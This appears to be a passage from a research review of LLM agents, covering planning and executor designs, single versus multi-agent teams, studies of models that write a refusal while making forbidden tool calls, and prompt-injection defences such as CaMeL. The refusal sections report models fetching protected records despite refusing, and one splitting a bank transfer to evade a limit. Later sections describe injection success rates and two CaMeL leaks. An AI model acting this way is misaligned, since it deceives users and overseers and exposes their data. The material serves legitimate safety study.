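Plan length can't explain WebArena's higher rates, although Oota and colleagues attribute them to short plans. Their text gives an average of 3.3 to 3.8 steps, but their table gives averages of 5.1 to 6.7, slightly longer than on Mind2Web. Agents also kept to 40–64% of WebArena plans with six or seven steps, compared with at most 31% on any other benchmark. Some of the difference may come from the measurement, because the matching rules varied by benchmark.

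Within each benchmark, agents kept long plans much less often than short ones. Some decline is inevitable, because a single missing step makes the whole plan count as broken. If an agent kept each step with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others, it would keep 33% of five-step plans, 21% of seven-step plans and 11% of ten-step plans. DeepSeek's results on Mind2Web are close to this pattern, so its agents may have been about as likely to keep each step of a long plan as each step of a short one. Gemma's drop on ALFWorld, from 50% at four or five steps to 5% at six or seven, is much too steep to be explained by plan length alone.

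The individual percentages are rough, and it can be hard to tell whether an agent has followed its plan. Two people who judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed on only 71 of them. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement with each other was 0.35, and the automatic check's agreement with them was 0.31 and 0.34.

Departing from a plan can also be sensible. In one run, the agent had to heat a tomato and put it in the bin. It wrote two plans, one that took the tomato from the fridge and one that took it from the countertop. It opened the fridge, then switched to the other plan, took the tomato from the countertop and heated it. But it then kept opening, closing and using the microwave, and after 20 actions it still hadn't gone to the bin, the next step in both plans.

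### What a matching executor adds

The executors built for each type of plan often did much better than a ReAct agent with a plan in its input. These are DeepSeek's success rates:

| Benchmark | Flat ReAct | Plan+ReAct | Model chooses the mode | Best single mode for all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0% | 48.0% | 72.1% | 91.8% (search) |
| Mind2Web | 5.8% | 3.8% | 5.1% | 5.7% (search) |
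| SWE-bench | 38.4% | 36.0% | 41.5% | 44.2% (hierarchical) |
| WebArena | 45.5% | 47.2% | 46.0% | 58.0% (search) |

In the paper's main results, DeepSeek's success rate rose from 0.48 with Plan+ReAct to 0.92 with the best single mode on the household chores, and from 0.36 to 0.44 on the software faults. The researchers identified the best mode after running all four on the same tasks. When the model chose the mode itself, as it would in ordinary use, the rates were 0.72 and about 0.42. Adding a written plan to a ReAct agent did little by itself, and on Mind2Web and SWE-bench, DeepSeek did slightly worse with a plan.

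Search also requires an environment that can be reset, because the executor runs each candidate plan from the start. Resetting is easy in a simulated kitchen, but a travel agent that worked this way on real websites would buy several flights before the judge picked the best run. Without search, DeepSeek's best result on ALFWorld was 84.0%, using the hierarchical mode, which is still 36 percentage points above Plan+ReAct.

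### A bad choice or bad execution

If an agent chooses a search plan and fails, it may have chosen the wrong mode or carried out the right one badly. To tell these causes apart, Oota and colleagues ran every mode on every task, regardless of which one the model chose.

Suppose there are four tasks. Search solves tasks A, B and C, and hierarchical planning solves A and D. Using search every time solves 75% of the tasks, and choosing the right mode for each task solves 100%. If the model chooses hierarchical planning for task B and fails, the choice caused the failure, because search would have worked. If no mode solves a task, a different choice would not have helped.

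On ALFWorld's household chores, DeepSeek's choices of mode lowered its score by about 20 percentage points compared with always using search. On SWE-bench's software tasks, its choices lowered the score by less than 3 points, while 45% of the tasks went unsolved in all four modes. Better choices would therefore have helped considerably with the chores, but most of the software failures had another cause.

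Luck complicates this analysis, because trying a task in all four modes gives the agent four chances to succeed. With DeepSeek, at least one of the four modes solved 95.3% of the ALFWorld tasks, but when the researchers ran search three times on each task, at least one attempt succeeded on 97.8%. Most of the apparent benefit of fitting the mode to the task came from the additional attempts.

The models also showed little sign of matching the mode to the task. The researchers randomly shuffled each model's choices among the tasks 5,000 times, keeping the number of times it chose each mode, and found that the real choices did no better than chance. Letting DeepSeek reason before choosing lowered its ALFWorld success from 72.1% to 65.6%. Adding eight worked examples to the prompt then raised it to 81.2%, but the gains on the other benchmarks were much smaller. A builder would probably do better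 to test all the modes on a sample of tasks and keep the best one.

### Order, completion and computation

Planning-as-Routing keeps the steps in order because its program issues them in order, so Oota and colleagues didn't apply their automatic check to its runs. The contrast with Plan+ReAct's 12–68% follows from the design and is not an experimental finding.

An executor can also follow a plan's order without finishing the plan. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek's hierarchical executor planned an average of 13.7 steps per task and completed 2.0 of them, but it repaired more faults than any other mode. The sequential executor repaired fewer faults but completed all its steps, presumably in part because it could rewrite them. Although these completion figures come from one run per task, they make it unlikely that the hierarchical mode did better because it carried out more of its plan. Dividing up the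 work or making more calls to the model may have mattered more.

A plan that read well did not guarantee success. Another language model graded the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3. DeepSeek's Plan+ReAct plans averaged 2.84 and succeeded 48% of the time, while its search plans averaged 2.53 and succeeded 91% of the time. Within each mode, the correlation between a plan's grade and its success was never above 0.18, so a supervisor who approved plans by reading them would have learned little about which runs would succeed.

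Search and hierarchical planning generally used more computation than the other modes, and search tried an average of 3.35 plans per task. For comparison, the researchers ran Flat ReAct three times on each task and had the same judge pick a run. This raised DeepSeek's success on ALFWorld from 44.0% to 52.6%. Success reached only 60.0% even when a task counted as solved if any of the three runs succeeded, so extra attempts don't explain search's 91.8%.

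Extra attempts could explain more of the gain on SWE-bench. Three ReAct runs and a judge reached 41.0%, and the hierarchical mode reached 44.2%, so repeated attempts without a plan gave 5 of the 8 points that the hierarchical mode gained over Plan+ReAct. The ReAct runs matched the number of attempts used by search but not the total computation used by the hierarchical mode. With that much computation, a ReAct agent might have done better or worse.

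### Actions that were never possible

An agent can follow its plan in order and still attempt something impossible. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) tested for this using formal rules for five small worlds. Three were standard planning puzzles, and the other two involved assigning hospital beds and distributing traffic among servers. The rules list each action's *preconditions*, meaning what must be true before it can happen. For example, a server can take more traffic only if its load is below its capacity. The agents received the rules in ordinary English, and a program checked every action against the formal version.

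Ten of the 50 tasks were impossible. In the *offline* setting, a model read the task and submitted a complete plan. In the *online* setting, an agent acted through tools and could inspect the current state at any time. An action with an unmet precondition ended the attempt.

All four models did worse online than offline. The best offline system, GPT-4o prompted to reason first, solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks (78%), while the best online system, GPT-4o with ReAct, solved 16 (40%).

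Any task that an agent could solve offline could also be solved online, so the design of the test does not explain the online agents' failures. An online agent could read the full description in four calls, write a complete plan as in the offline setting, and then carry it out. For a task that needed ten actions, this would take 15 calls including the final submission, and the agent had 30. Inspecting the state before every action would bring the total to 25.

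The agents inspected the state before only 7.3% of their actions, although their instructions advised them to do so when unsure. In 58% of the attempts in which an agent acted at all, it never inspected the state. Unmet preconditions caused 84% of the online failures on solvable tasks. Lack of inspection can't be the whole explanation, since the offline models couldn't inspect anything and did better. The researchers suspect that the online agents committed to individual actions before they had a complete plan.

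Planning first had an advantage in these worlds because nothing changed unless the agent changed it. A correct plan stayed correct, so an agent gained little from being able to adapt. A plan made entirely in advance would be less useful on a travel site where flights sell out. The penalty was also harsher than on many real websites, which would reject an impossible request and let the agent try again.

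The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each, all much less capable than the models of late 2026. The researchers chose models without built-in extended reasoning because the prompting methods under test were designed for such models. They ran each system once per task. The success rates therefore can't be applied to current agents, but those agents could still have the same kinds of fault.

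One of those faults was a failure to give up on impossible tasks. The systems recognised that a task was impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts, but they wrongly called a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts. In the trip example, an agent like this would keep trying to book a flight that met all the conditions even if none existed.

### Blocking an impossible action

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues conclude that the model should not decide whether to check. They recommend a *validator*, a program that compares each proposed action with the rules and the current state. If a server is full, the validator blocks a request to send it more traffic, and the agent can then choose another action. A validator is a kind of runtime monitor, but it has no safe controller to fall back on. After blocking an action, it returns control to the model that proposed it.

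The study did not test whether the agents would recover after a block, but a related test gives reason for doubt. In one version of the online agent, a second call to the same model reviewed each proposed action and could reject it. This critic saw only the record that the agent had seen and couldn't inspect the state. With the critic, unmet preconditions ended 66% of attempts on solvable tasks, compared with 67% without it, and the share of attempts that ran out of calls rose from 0.6% to 15%. A validator would correctly reject impossible actions, but an agent that kept proposing them would still run out of calls.

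A validator also accepts bad actions if they are possible. When Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite planned offline without special prompting, 45% of its plans for solvable tasks contained only possible actions, but just 25% reached the goal. A taxi at 4:45 is a valid booking even if the flight now lands later. To block it, the validator would need the new landing time and a rule that a taxi must not come before the flight lands. Somebody has to write such rules, which is feasible for hospital beds but much harder for every website an agent might visit.

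### The case for one continuous agent

Some researchers doubt that splitting the work among several agents helps at all, mainly because information gets lost. A single agent has access to the full record at every step. Agents that share a task have to compress their records into messages, which leave out details. In the trip example, a single agent still has the page about the sold-out flight in its record when it books the taxi, but a separate taxi agent has only the messages it was sent, which may not mention the flight.

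Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, set out this argument and tested when it holds. They compared a single agent with four designs for teams:

- **Independent:** the agents work alone, and a program joins their answers without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator gives out work and checks the results.
- **Decentralised:** the agents discuss the task with one another.
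- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, which can also exchange some messages directly.

Only the designs with an orchestrator resemble a split between deciding and acting. All systems had the same tools and a matched computing budget, so a team had to share what a single agent could spend alone. The researchers tested nine models on six benchmarks, with these changes in average success relative to the single agent:

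| Tasks | Worst team design | Best team design |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% | +9% |
| Office work | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% | +2% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench) | −15% | −2% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

In financial analysis, agents could examine different sources at the same time, and a centralised team raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. In Minecraft crafting, each step depends on the last. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three separate agents, although the recipe took a single lookup and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used much of its budget on messages.

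Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. In office work, however, a single agent succeeded 63% of the time, and the decentralised team still did slightly better. Their statistical model accounts for 37% of the variation in results, although it correctly predicted the best design for 87% of the configurations held back to test it. The two software benchmarks, repair and command-line work, used only 20 tasks each.

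Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the text the agents generated, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how much more often the teams failed. In a direct comparison of failure rates, teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. If a single agent fails on 40% of tasks, that means a team failure rate of 44–52%. By both measures, teams whose agents checked one another's work contained errors better than independent teams, which had no way to catch an error because nothing compared their agents' answers.

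Other evidence supports using a single agent. Kim and colleagues cite research by Gao and colleagues in which the benefits of teams shrank as the underlying models improved. *Beyond the Leaderboard*, which reviewed 27 papers, found that adding more structure around a model did not consistently make it more reliable. But a single agent's continuous memory also preserves its mistakes. An agent that wrongly believes it has booked the 5:15 flight will reread that belief at every later step. A separate checker could correct the mistake by looking at the booking itself.

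The two studies' results appear to conflict on SWE-bench, where an orchestrator with workers helped in Oota's experiment and slightly hurt in Kim's. Differences in model strength may explain some of this. Most of Kim's models were above the 45% threshold on that benchmark, while all of Oota's were below it. In Oota's experiment, the two weaker models repaired 13% and 18% of the faults alone and gained 15 to 16 percentage points from the hierarchical mode, while DeepSeek repaired 38% alone and gained 6. The budgets also differed. Kim's teams had a fixed budget that also had to cover coordination, while Oota's hierarchical agents could use more computation than the single agent.

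The threshold fits the household tasks less well. Qwen succeeded on 54% of them as a single agent and still improved to 71% in the hierarchical mode. Giving the single agent as much computation as the hierarchical mode uses would show how much of that gain came from dividing the work.

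## Models that refuse in words and act through their tools

A language model can refuse a request in its reply and then carry it out through its tools. This is possible because the reply and the tool calls are separate outputs, and the software around the model acts only on the calls.

### Two outputs from one model

A single response from a language model can contain both ordinary text and a tool call, as an example in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* shows. The developer's software runs the call and returns the result, as in a ReAct agent's loop. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, this loop continues as long as the model's responses carry a marker that requests a tool. The wording of the responses does not affect whether it continues. OpenAI's *function calling* guide describes the same arrangement, in which the developer's code takes the actions that the model suggests.

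Suppose a library member asks an assistant for a neighbour's borrowing record. The model writes "I can't share another member's record", but in the same response it calls a tool to look up the record. The software runs the call and adds the record to the conversation, where the model can use it in its next reply. The member hasn't seen the record, but it has left the database. If the tool had emailed the record to the member, the member would have received it despite the refusal.

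The model can also make the call first, receive the record, and then decline to share it. A person who reads only the final reply can't tell either case from a proper refusal. A developer could make the software discard any call that comes with a refusal, but the software would have to recognise refusals in free text. It also couldn't undo a call from an earlier round.

### A refusal and a forbidden call in the same run

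Arnold Cartagena and Ariane Teixeira measured this contradiction in *Mind the Gap* (February 2026; unrelated to the robotics paper of the same name). They gave six models simulated tools in six fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. In seven scenarios per field, they asked the models for something forbidden, usually protected data. They made some requests openly and in others used known tricks for getting around a model's safety training.

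The researchers ran every scenario under three versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The neutral version contained an instruction to use tools to help. The safety-reinforced version added an instruction to check that each call was authorised, and the tool-encouraging version added one to call tools proactively. The researchers collected 17,420 usable runs, including control runs with permitted requests.

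Let F be the set of forbidden calls that the model attempted in a run. The two main measures are:

gap = 1 if F is not empty, and the final reply contains a refusal and no personal data

leak = 1 if F is not empty, and the reply contains personal data

A run can't count as both. The table shows percentages of the runs with forbidden requests:

| Model | No forbidden call: neutral | Safety-reinforced | Tool-encouraging | Gap: neutral | Safety-reinforced | Tool-encouraging |
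|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 | 21 | 7 | 28 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 | 7 | 4 | 8 |

Every model still produced gap cases under the safety-reinforced prompt, 219 in total, or about 5% of the runs. The model made one forbidden call in 167 of them and two in the other 52. Nearly half of the cases came from the legal scenarios.

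A low gap rate doesn't mean a model is safe, because a model that never refuses has a gap rate of zero. Under the tool-encouraging prompt, DeepSeek had a gap rate of 1% but attempted forbidden calls in half of its runs. The share of refusals that came with a forbidden call is more useful to anyone who relies on refusals. For GPT-5.2, this share was 79% under the same prompt (211 of 266 refusals). Under the safety-reinforced prompt, it ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek.

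### What the runtime rules changed

In a third of the runs, a runtime monitor blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from the tools' results. Under the neutral prompt, it reduced leaks by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The models still attempted forbidden calls about as often as they did without the monitor, although the test could have missed a drop smaller than 10 to 13 points.

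The experiment's design made that second result almost inevitable. A model received no information about the rules until they blocked one of its calls, and by then the run already counted as an attempt. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model told about the rules in advance would make fewer attempts. Cartagena and Teixeira left what models do after a block to future research.

Blocking also seems to have inflated the gap count. The published rates imply about 1,000 gap cases across the three prompts, but a separate analysis of the runs without blocking found 511. About half of the cases therefore came from the one-third of runs in which the monitor blocked calls. After a block, the model has no data to reveal and may write "I cannot access these records", which the scoring program could count as a refusal. Some of the 219 cases may therefore be accurate reports of a blocked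 call, but this can't explain the 511 cases without blocking.

In one run, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the request was an attempt to manipulate it, but decided to go ahead and let the tools' access controls determine whether the user had permission. It tried to read four passwords and access keys, and the monitor blocked the calls. The passwords and keys would have been unprotected if the developer had relied on Claude to refuse while Claude relied on access controls that didn't exist.

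### The same request with and without tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared separate runs of matching requests. Their 2,304 prompts covered finance, healthcare, education and law. They wrote each request in three versions: one for a model without tools, one for a model with tools, and one that also pressured the model to comply. Half of the requests were harmless, which left 384 harmful ones for each model.

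Their measure covers only the requests that a model refused in chat:

gap = requests refused in chat but answered with an unsafe call when tools were available / all requests refused in chat

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Gap, ordinary wording | Gap, under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
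| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

The highest figure, 66%, applies to one model under pressure. Instructions to be careful narrowed the gap for every model, from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

These gaps don't necessarily mean that a model contradicted itself within one response, since it may refuse in chat and openly comply when it has tools. The prompts with tools also name the tool to use, so tool access isn't the only difference between the two versions. A model without tools can't fetch a patient's record, so some of its chat refusals may have reflected inability rather than caution.

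Still, some responses did contradict themselves. In one, Gemma wrote that it had only simulated a call and would not execute it, but the same response contained a real call for a privileged legal file. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, measured how often this happens in seven small open-weight models that could fetch web pages. When these models answered a harmful request with a call, they also wrote a refusal in the same response 33.6% of the time.

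### A weaker refusal signal inside the model

Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside their five models. They recorded the numbers that represented the prompt inside each model just before it began its response, then calculated the average difference in these numbers between harmful and harmless requests. They treated the strength of that difference in a given prompt as a *refusal signal*.

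In four of the five models, all except Llama, the signal was weaker when tools were available. In all five, a weaker signal was associated with unsafe calls. When one unsafe run and one safe run were picked at random, the unsafe run had the weaker signal 76% to 86% of the time.

To test whether the weak signal caused the unsafe calls, the researchers set it to the strength it had for the matching chat request and ran the models again. This prevented 13% of Llama's unsafe calls, 20% of Mistral's, 24% of Qwen's and 34% of Command R's. It prevented 90% of Gemma's, but Gemma had made only about 40. In most of the prevented cases, the model made no call rather than making a safer one. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe.

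Strengthening the signal further could remove nearly all unsafe calls, but in Mistral and Llama this also removed 87% to 90% of the calls on harmless requests. The signal apparently affects whether a model acts much more than which action it takes. Its name may also be an overstatement, because deleting the signal made Qwen and Gemma refuse more harmful chat requests, not fewer.

### Why refusals don't carry over

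Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that refusal training mainly targets text and doesn't fully affect the partly separate process that produces tool calls. The separation can't be complete, because adding safety instructions to the prompt reduced forbidden calls in all six models they tested.

Nawal and colleagues tested the idea more directly and found evidence that training on text can change tool calls, but not reliably. They trained each of seven models on 80 written refusals and 80 ordinary answers, with no tool calls among the examples. In three models, the share of harmful requests that led to a call fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, to between roughly 28% and 51%, and these models still made about 95% or more of the harmless calls. The other four lost some or all of their normal tool use, so their results are hard to interpret. The team also trained each model only once.

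A developer's training for tool use could also work against refusal. Anthropic says it has optimised Claude on thousands of successful examples of using its standard tools. If a developer's examples rarely show a model choosing not to call a tool, the model may learn to make calls more thoroughly than it learns to decline them. This remains a guess, because the developers' training data was not available for any of these studies.

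The change of format seems to matter too. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models, changing the conditions one step at a time. Describing the models as agents had little consistent effect. Showing them the tools lowered refusals in all eight, even when they were told to answer in ordinary prose, and telling them to make a tool call lowered refusals further. Llama 3.1 8B refused 94% of harmful requests in chat, 55% when it could see the tools and 10% when told to call one.

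The models still registered that the requests were harmful. A measure of harmfulness that the researchers derived from chat distinguished harmful from harmless requests even when tools were present, but the models refused only at a higher level of it. This is compatible with the explanation about training, because training may be what makes models less ready to refuse when they have tools. Part of the difference in refusal rates may come from the grading, since an AI judge assessed the chat replies and a program searched for tool calls in the other conditions. Rodríguez and colleagues don't claim to know what causes the difference.

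The evidence is mixed on whether pressure to finish the task causes the problem. In *Mind the Gap*, the tool-encouraging prompt led five of the six models to make more forbidden calls, but the sixth, DeepSeek, made fewer calls of every kind. In the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, pressure widened the gap in two models, left it unchanged in two and slightly narrowed it in one.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested models on ordinary payment requests in a simulated bank. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger payment to avoid the limit. In one case, a model refused in chat to transfer $2,000, but with tools it sent two transfers of $1,000. It appears to have been trying to complete the task. Urgency can't be the main cause of the violations, because Llama 3.1 broke the rules in 63%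 of plain requests and in only 12% of those presented as emergencies.

The experiments suggest that models refuse less readily when they are shown tools, and that refusals learned in text only partly carry over to tool use. Pressure sometimes makes this worse, but it also happens without pressure.

### Attempted calls and completed harm

None of these experiments harmed anyone outside a simulation, and they counted different things as failures:

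| Study | What counted as a failure | What happened to the call |
|---|---|---|
| *Mind the Gap* | A forbidden call, according to fixed rules. In most fields, this meant any call to a tool for accessing sensitive data | Simulated tools returned invented data, or the monitor blocked the call |
| Gupta and colleagues | A call that broke one of 20 fixed rules, for example by requesting protected data or omitting an approval | Nobody ran it |
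| Nawal and colleagues | A final answer that an AI judge rated as harmful | The tool returned a saved web page |
| Yu and colleagues | A transfer over the limit, or one split to avoid it | The simulated bank blocked it or completed it |

Fixed rules give the same verdict every time, but it can be wrong. When the requests were permitted, the rules in *Mind the Gap* still flagged 3.8% of runs overall and 14.2% of DeepSeek's runs. Gupta and colleagues' rules flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs, depending on the model.

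An unsafe tool call may also achieve nothing in a real system. In one example from Gupta and colleagues, the user didn't supply a patient number, so the model made up "12345" and requested that patient's protected data. A real hospital might have no such patient, or might reject the request because it lacked a password. But a tool that sends money can do its harm before the model writes its reply.

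Yu and colleagues compared attempted violations with completed ones. In requests that required some arithmetic, Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of runs and completed one in 41%. They conclude that counting only completed violations understates the risk. But 41% is half of 82%, and the bank blocked every violation in half of the runs, so the blocking may explain the whole difference. If so, Llama completed every forbidden transfer it attempted unless the bank blocked it.

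The failure rates probably don't apply to the newest models. Cartagena and Teixeira collected their data in February 2026, before developers released newer models. Gupta and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, and used a newer model, Claude Opus 5, only to grade the replies.

### Testing the model together with its tools

A model that does well on a chat-only test may still be unsafe with tools. Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B refused almost the same share of harmful requests in chat, but the gap between refusing in words and acting through tools was more than twice as large for Qwen. A developer who compared only their chat results would not have seen this difference.

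Counting only the calls can mislead as well. Nawal and colleagues found that Mistral-7B fetched a page for just 7.8% of harmful requests. All of its answers after a call were harmful, but so were 64.5% of its answers without one:

P(harm) = P(call) × P(harm after a call) + P(no call) × P(harm without a call)

= 0.078 × 1.00 + 0.922 × 0.645 ≈ 0.67

A test that looked only for harm after a call would have put the rate at about 8% instead of 67%.

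A model can also score well by hardly using its tools. Under the neutral prompt in *Mind the Gap*, Claude made no tool calls in 74% of the runs with forbidden requests. Cartagena and Teixeira attribute most of its lead to avoiding tools. That description may be unfair, because making no call is often the right response to a forbidden request. To tell whether a model is being cautious or just rarely uses its tools, a test has to include permitted tasks and check that the model completes them. The study's control runs checked only for forbidden calls.

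The test also has to use the finished product's tools, permissions and system prompt. Changing only the prompt raised the share of GPT-5.2 runs without a forbidden call from 16% to 73%, so a developer who rewrites the prompt or adds a tool needs to test the system again. During operation, a monitor has to check each call before the software runs it, as a self-driving car's monitor has to check the path rather than the explanation. Narrow permissions limit the damage from any call the monitor misses.

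## CaMeL: separating planning from untrusted data to stop prompt injection

In the experiments on refusals, the harmful request came from the user, but an attacker can also hide one in something an agent reads while doing a harmless task. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes an assistant that manages a person's email and receives a message telling it to delete all their emails. If the assistant does so, the sender has carried out a *prompt injection*, in which a system follows text planted in its data as if it were an instruction.

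Prompt injection is a failure caused by letting one model both read untrusted text and use tools. A model that reads email but has no tools can at worst write a misleading summary, and strangers can't inject instructions into a model with tools if it receives only the user's words. A model that does both receives the email and the user's request as a single stream of text, so the email's contents can act as a command. According to Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, nobody knows a reliable way to make a model obey the user's text while only processing the email's.

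### Why a planner and an executor are not enough

Dividing the agent into a planner and an executor does not by itself stop prompt injection. *PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested planner-executor systems in which the planner can revise the plan after the executor reports back. Its 84 ordinary tasks came from AgentDojo, a widely used test in which an agent works with a simulated bank account, office chat, travel service, and email and calendar.

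The researchers first gave the systems malicious tasks directly, as if the user were the attacker. Depending on the models, the systems carried out 81–93% of the harmful actions, such as payments to an attacker, and 69–81% of the requests to leak private data. Attempts to waste computing resources succeeded 73–100% of the time.

They then inserted attacks at different points while the systems worked on ordinary tasks. The table shows how often the attacks led to a harmful action:

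| Where the attack entered | GPT models | Gemini models |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's first input | 82% | 89% |
| Planner's message to the executor | 61% | 85% |
| Executor's report to the planner | 76% | 78% |
| Planner's system prompt | 84% | 85% |
| Executor's system prompt | 71% | 85% |

Attacks on the planner usually did more damage than attacks on the executor, probably because a corrupted plan affects every later subtask, while a corrupted executor may spoil only one. With Gemini, however, it made no difference which system prompt the attacker changed.

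The executor's report is the most relevant entry point for prompt injection because it contains the tools' results, including any outside text. Dong and colleagues classify an attack through the report as an attack on the executor, but the planner reads the report and decides what to do next. The other entry points assume an attacker who can already alter the system's input, internal messages or settings, so the rates for those entry points don't apply to a stranger who can only send an email. The study shows that the split doesn't stop attacks, but without a single-agent system for comparison, it can't show whether the split makes them easier or harder.

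The systems had no barrier between the two parts, which is normal. Most frameworks for combining agents let each agent act on messages without verifying them, according to He, Xing and colleagues (2026) in *Position*.

Dong and colleagues also tested giving the planner and executor a memory of earlier steps, and measured the effect on ordinary tasks but not on attacks. Giving the planner a memory raised the share of tasks completed by 11 to 34 percentage points across nine pairs of models. Also giving the executor its own memory changed little for the GPT and DeepSeek pairs, but added about 10 points when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the planner.

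Flexible replanning therefore makes a system less secure. A planner works much better when it has a record of what has happened so far, but outside text can reach the planner through that record.

Within each model family, the pairs that completed more ordinary tasks also tended to carry out more attacks, perhaps because a model that follows instructions well also follows malicious ones. The evidence for this trade-off is thin because the researchers tested only three pairs per family, and the differences in their main example were small. One pair completed 72% of tasks and 82.5% of harmful attacks, while the other completed 70% and 81%.

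### CaMeL's three parts

A filter that detects malicious text is one possible defence. Willison objects that a filter with a 99% detection rate is still inadequate, because an attacker can keep trying until something gets through. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, instead limits what outside text can affect, whether or not anything recognises the attack. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It has three parts:

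- The *privileged model* receives the user's request and writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees the contents of an email, a file or a web page.
- The *quarantined model* reads untrusted text and answers specific questions about it, in a fixed format such as an email address. It has no tools.
- The *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It tags each value with where it came from and who may read it, and a value computed from other values inherits their tags. Before each tool call, it checks a security policy.

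A policy is a short function that checks a tool call and its arguments, then allows or denies the call (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) makes explicit in its formal analysis that the interpreter sets the tags, not either model. Injected text therefore can't tag itself as trustworthy.

The two models come from the *dual-LLM pattern*, which Willison proposed in 2023. Debenedetti and colleagues added the tags and policies because the two models alone don't stop every prompt injection.

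### Sending Bob a document

Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that his email address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model might write this program:

```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
name     = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
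document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(address, document)
```

An attacker who tampers with the notes can't change the program, for example by adding a line that deletes files or sends a second email, because the privileged model wrote it before anything opened the notes. But the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the last line of the program would then send the document to the attacker.

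The policy check deals with this because the interpreter has recorded that the address came from the notes, which are untrusted. A policy for sending email might allow the call without the user's approval only if the recipient is on a list of trusted addresses that includes Bob's usual one. An email to the attacker's address would then need the user's approval.

The policy doesn't establish whose address it is. If Bob has a new address, the user gets the same question and has to know whether the address is his. Frequent questions also lead people to approve without reading them. If the attacker changes the document's name instead, Bob receives the wrong file unless another policy restricts which files he may read.

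### What the program stops and what the policies stop

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, separated these two kinds of protection by rerunning CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, pairing each of 16 user tasks with each of nine attacks to get 144 pairs. In 97 pairs, the attack needed a tool call that would never appear in a program for the user's task. For example, a program that summarises recent transactions has no line that sends money. In the other 47, the program could already contain the call the attacker needed, so the outcome depended on the values.

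With policies off, attacks succeeded in 5 of 622 completed runs. Three were among the 47 pairs where values mattered, and two were among the 97 where the fixed program should have been enough. In those two, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and the privileged model wrote a program that matched each instruction in the file to a tool. This let the file's contents determine the actions again. With policies on, no attack succeeded in 588 completed runs.

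Garby and colleagues also found two leaks in CaMeL. CaMeL correctly blocks a program that sends an email only if a secret bank balance is above some amount, because the email would reveal something about the balance. But it tags a variable as secret only when a secret affects an assignment that runs. If a program skips an assignment when the balance is high, the unchanged variable reveals this without being tagged secret. The other leak comes from CaMeL's retry loop, which runs outside the interpreter. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest. CaMeL has no formal proof that rules out such leaks, though an ordinary injected email may not be able to exploit them.

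CaMeL's policies also check one call at a time, so a limit on each transfer wouldn't stop an agent from splitting a larger payment into smaller ones, as one model did in the simulated bank.

### Results on AgentDojo

Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Other teams found a much larger loss:

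| Source | Tasks completed with CaMeL, without attacks | Comparison | Successful attacks with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* | 29 of 97 (30%) | 59 of 97 (61%) with SecureClaw, another defence | 0 of 629 |
| *AgentSys* | 30% | More than twice as many without a defence | 0% |
| Garby and colleagues, banking tasks only | 18 of 48 (37.5%) with each of two models | 67% and 71% with CaMeL's policies off | 0 of 588 |

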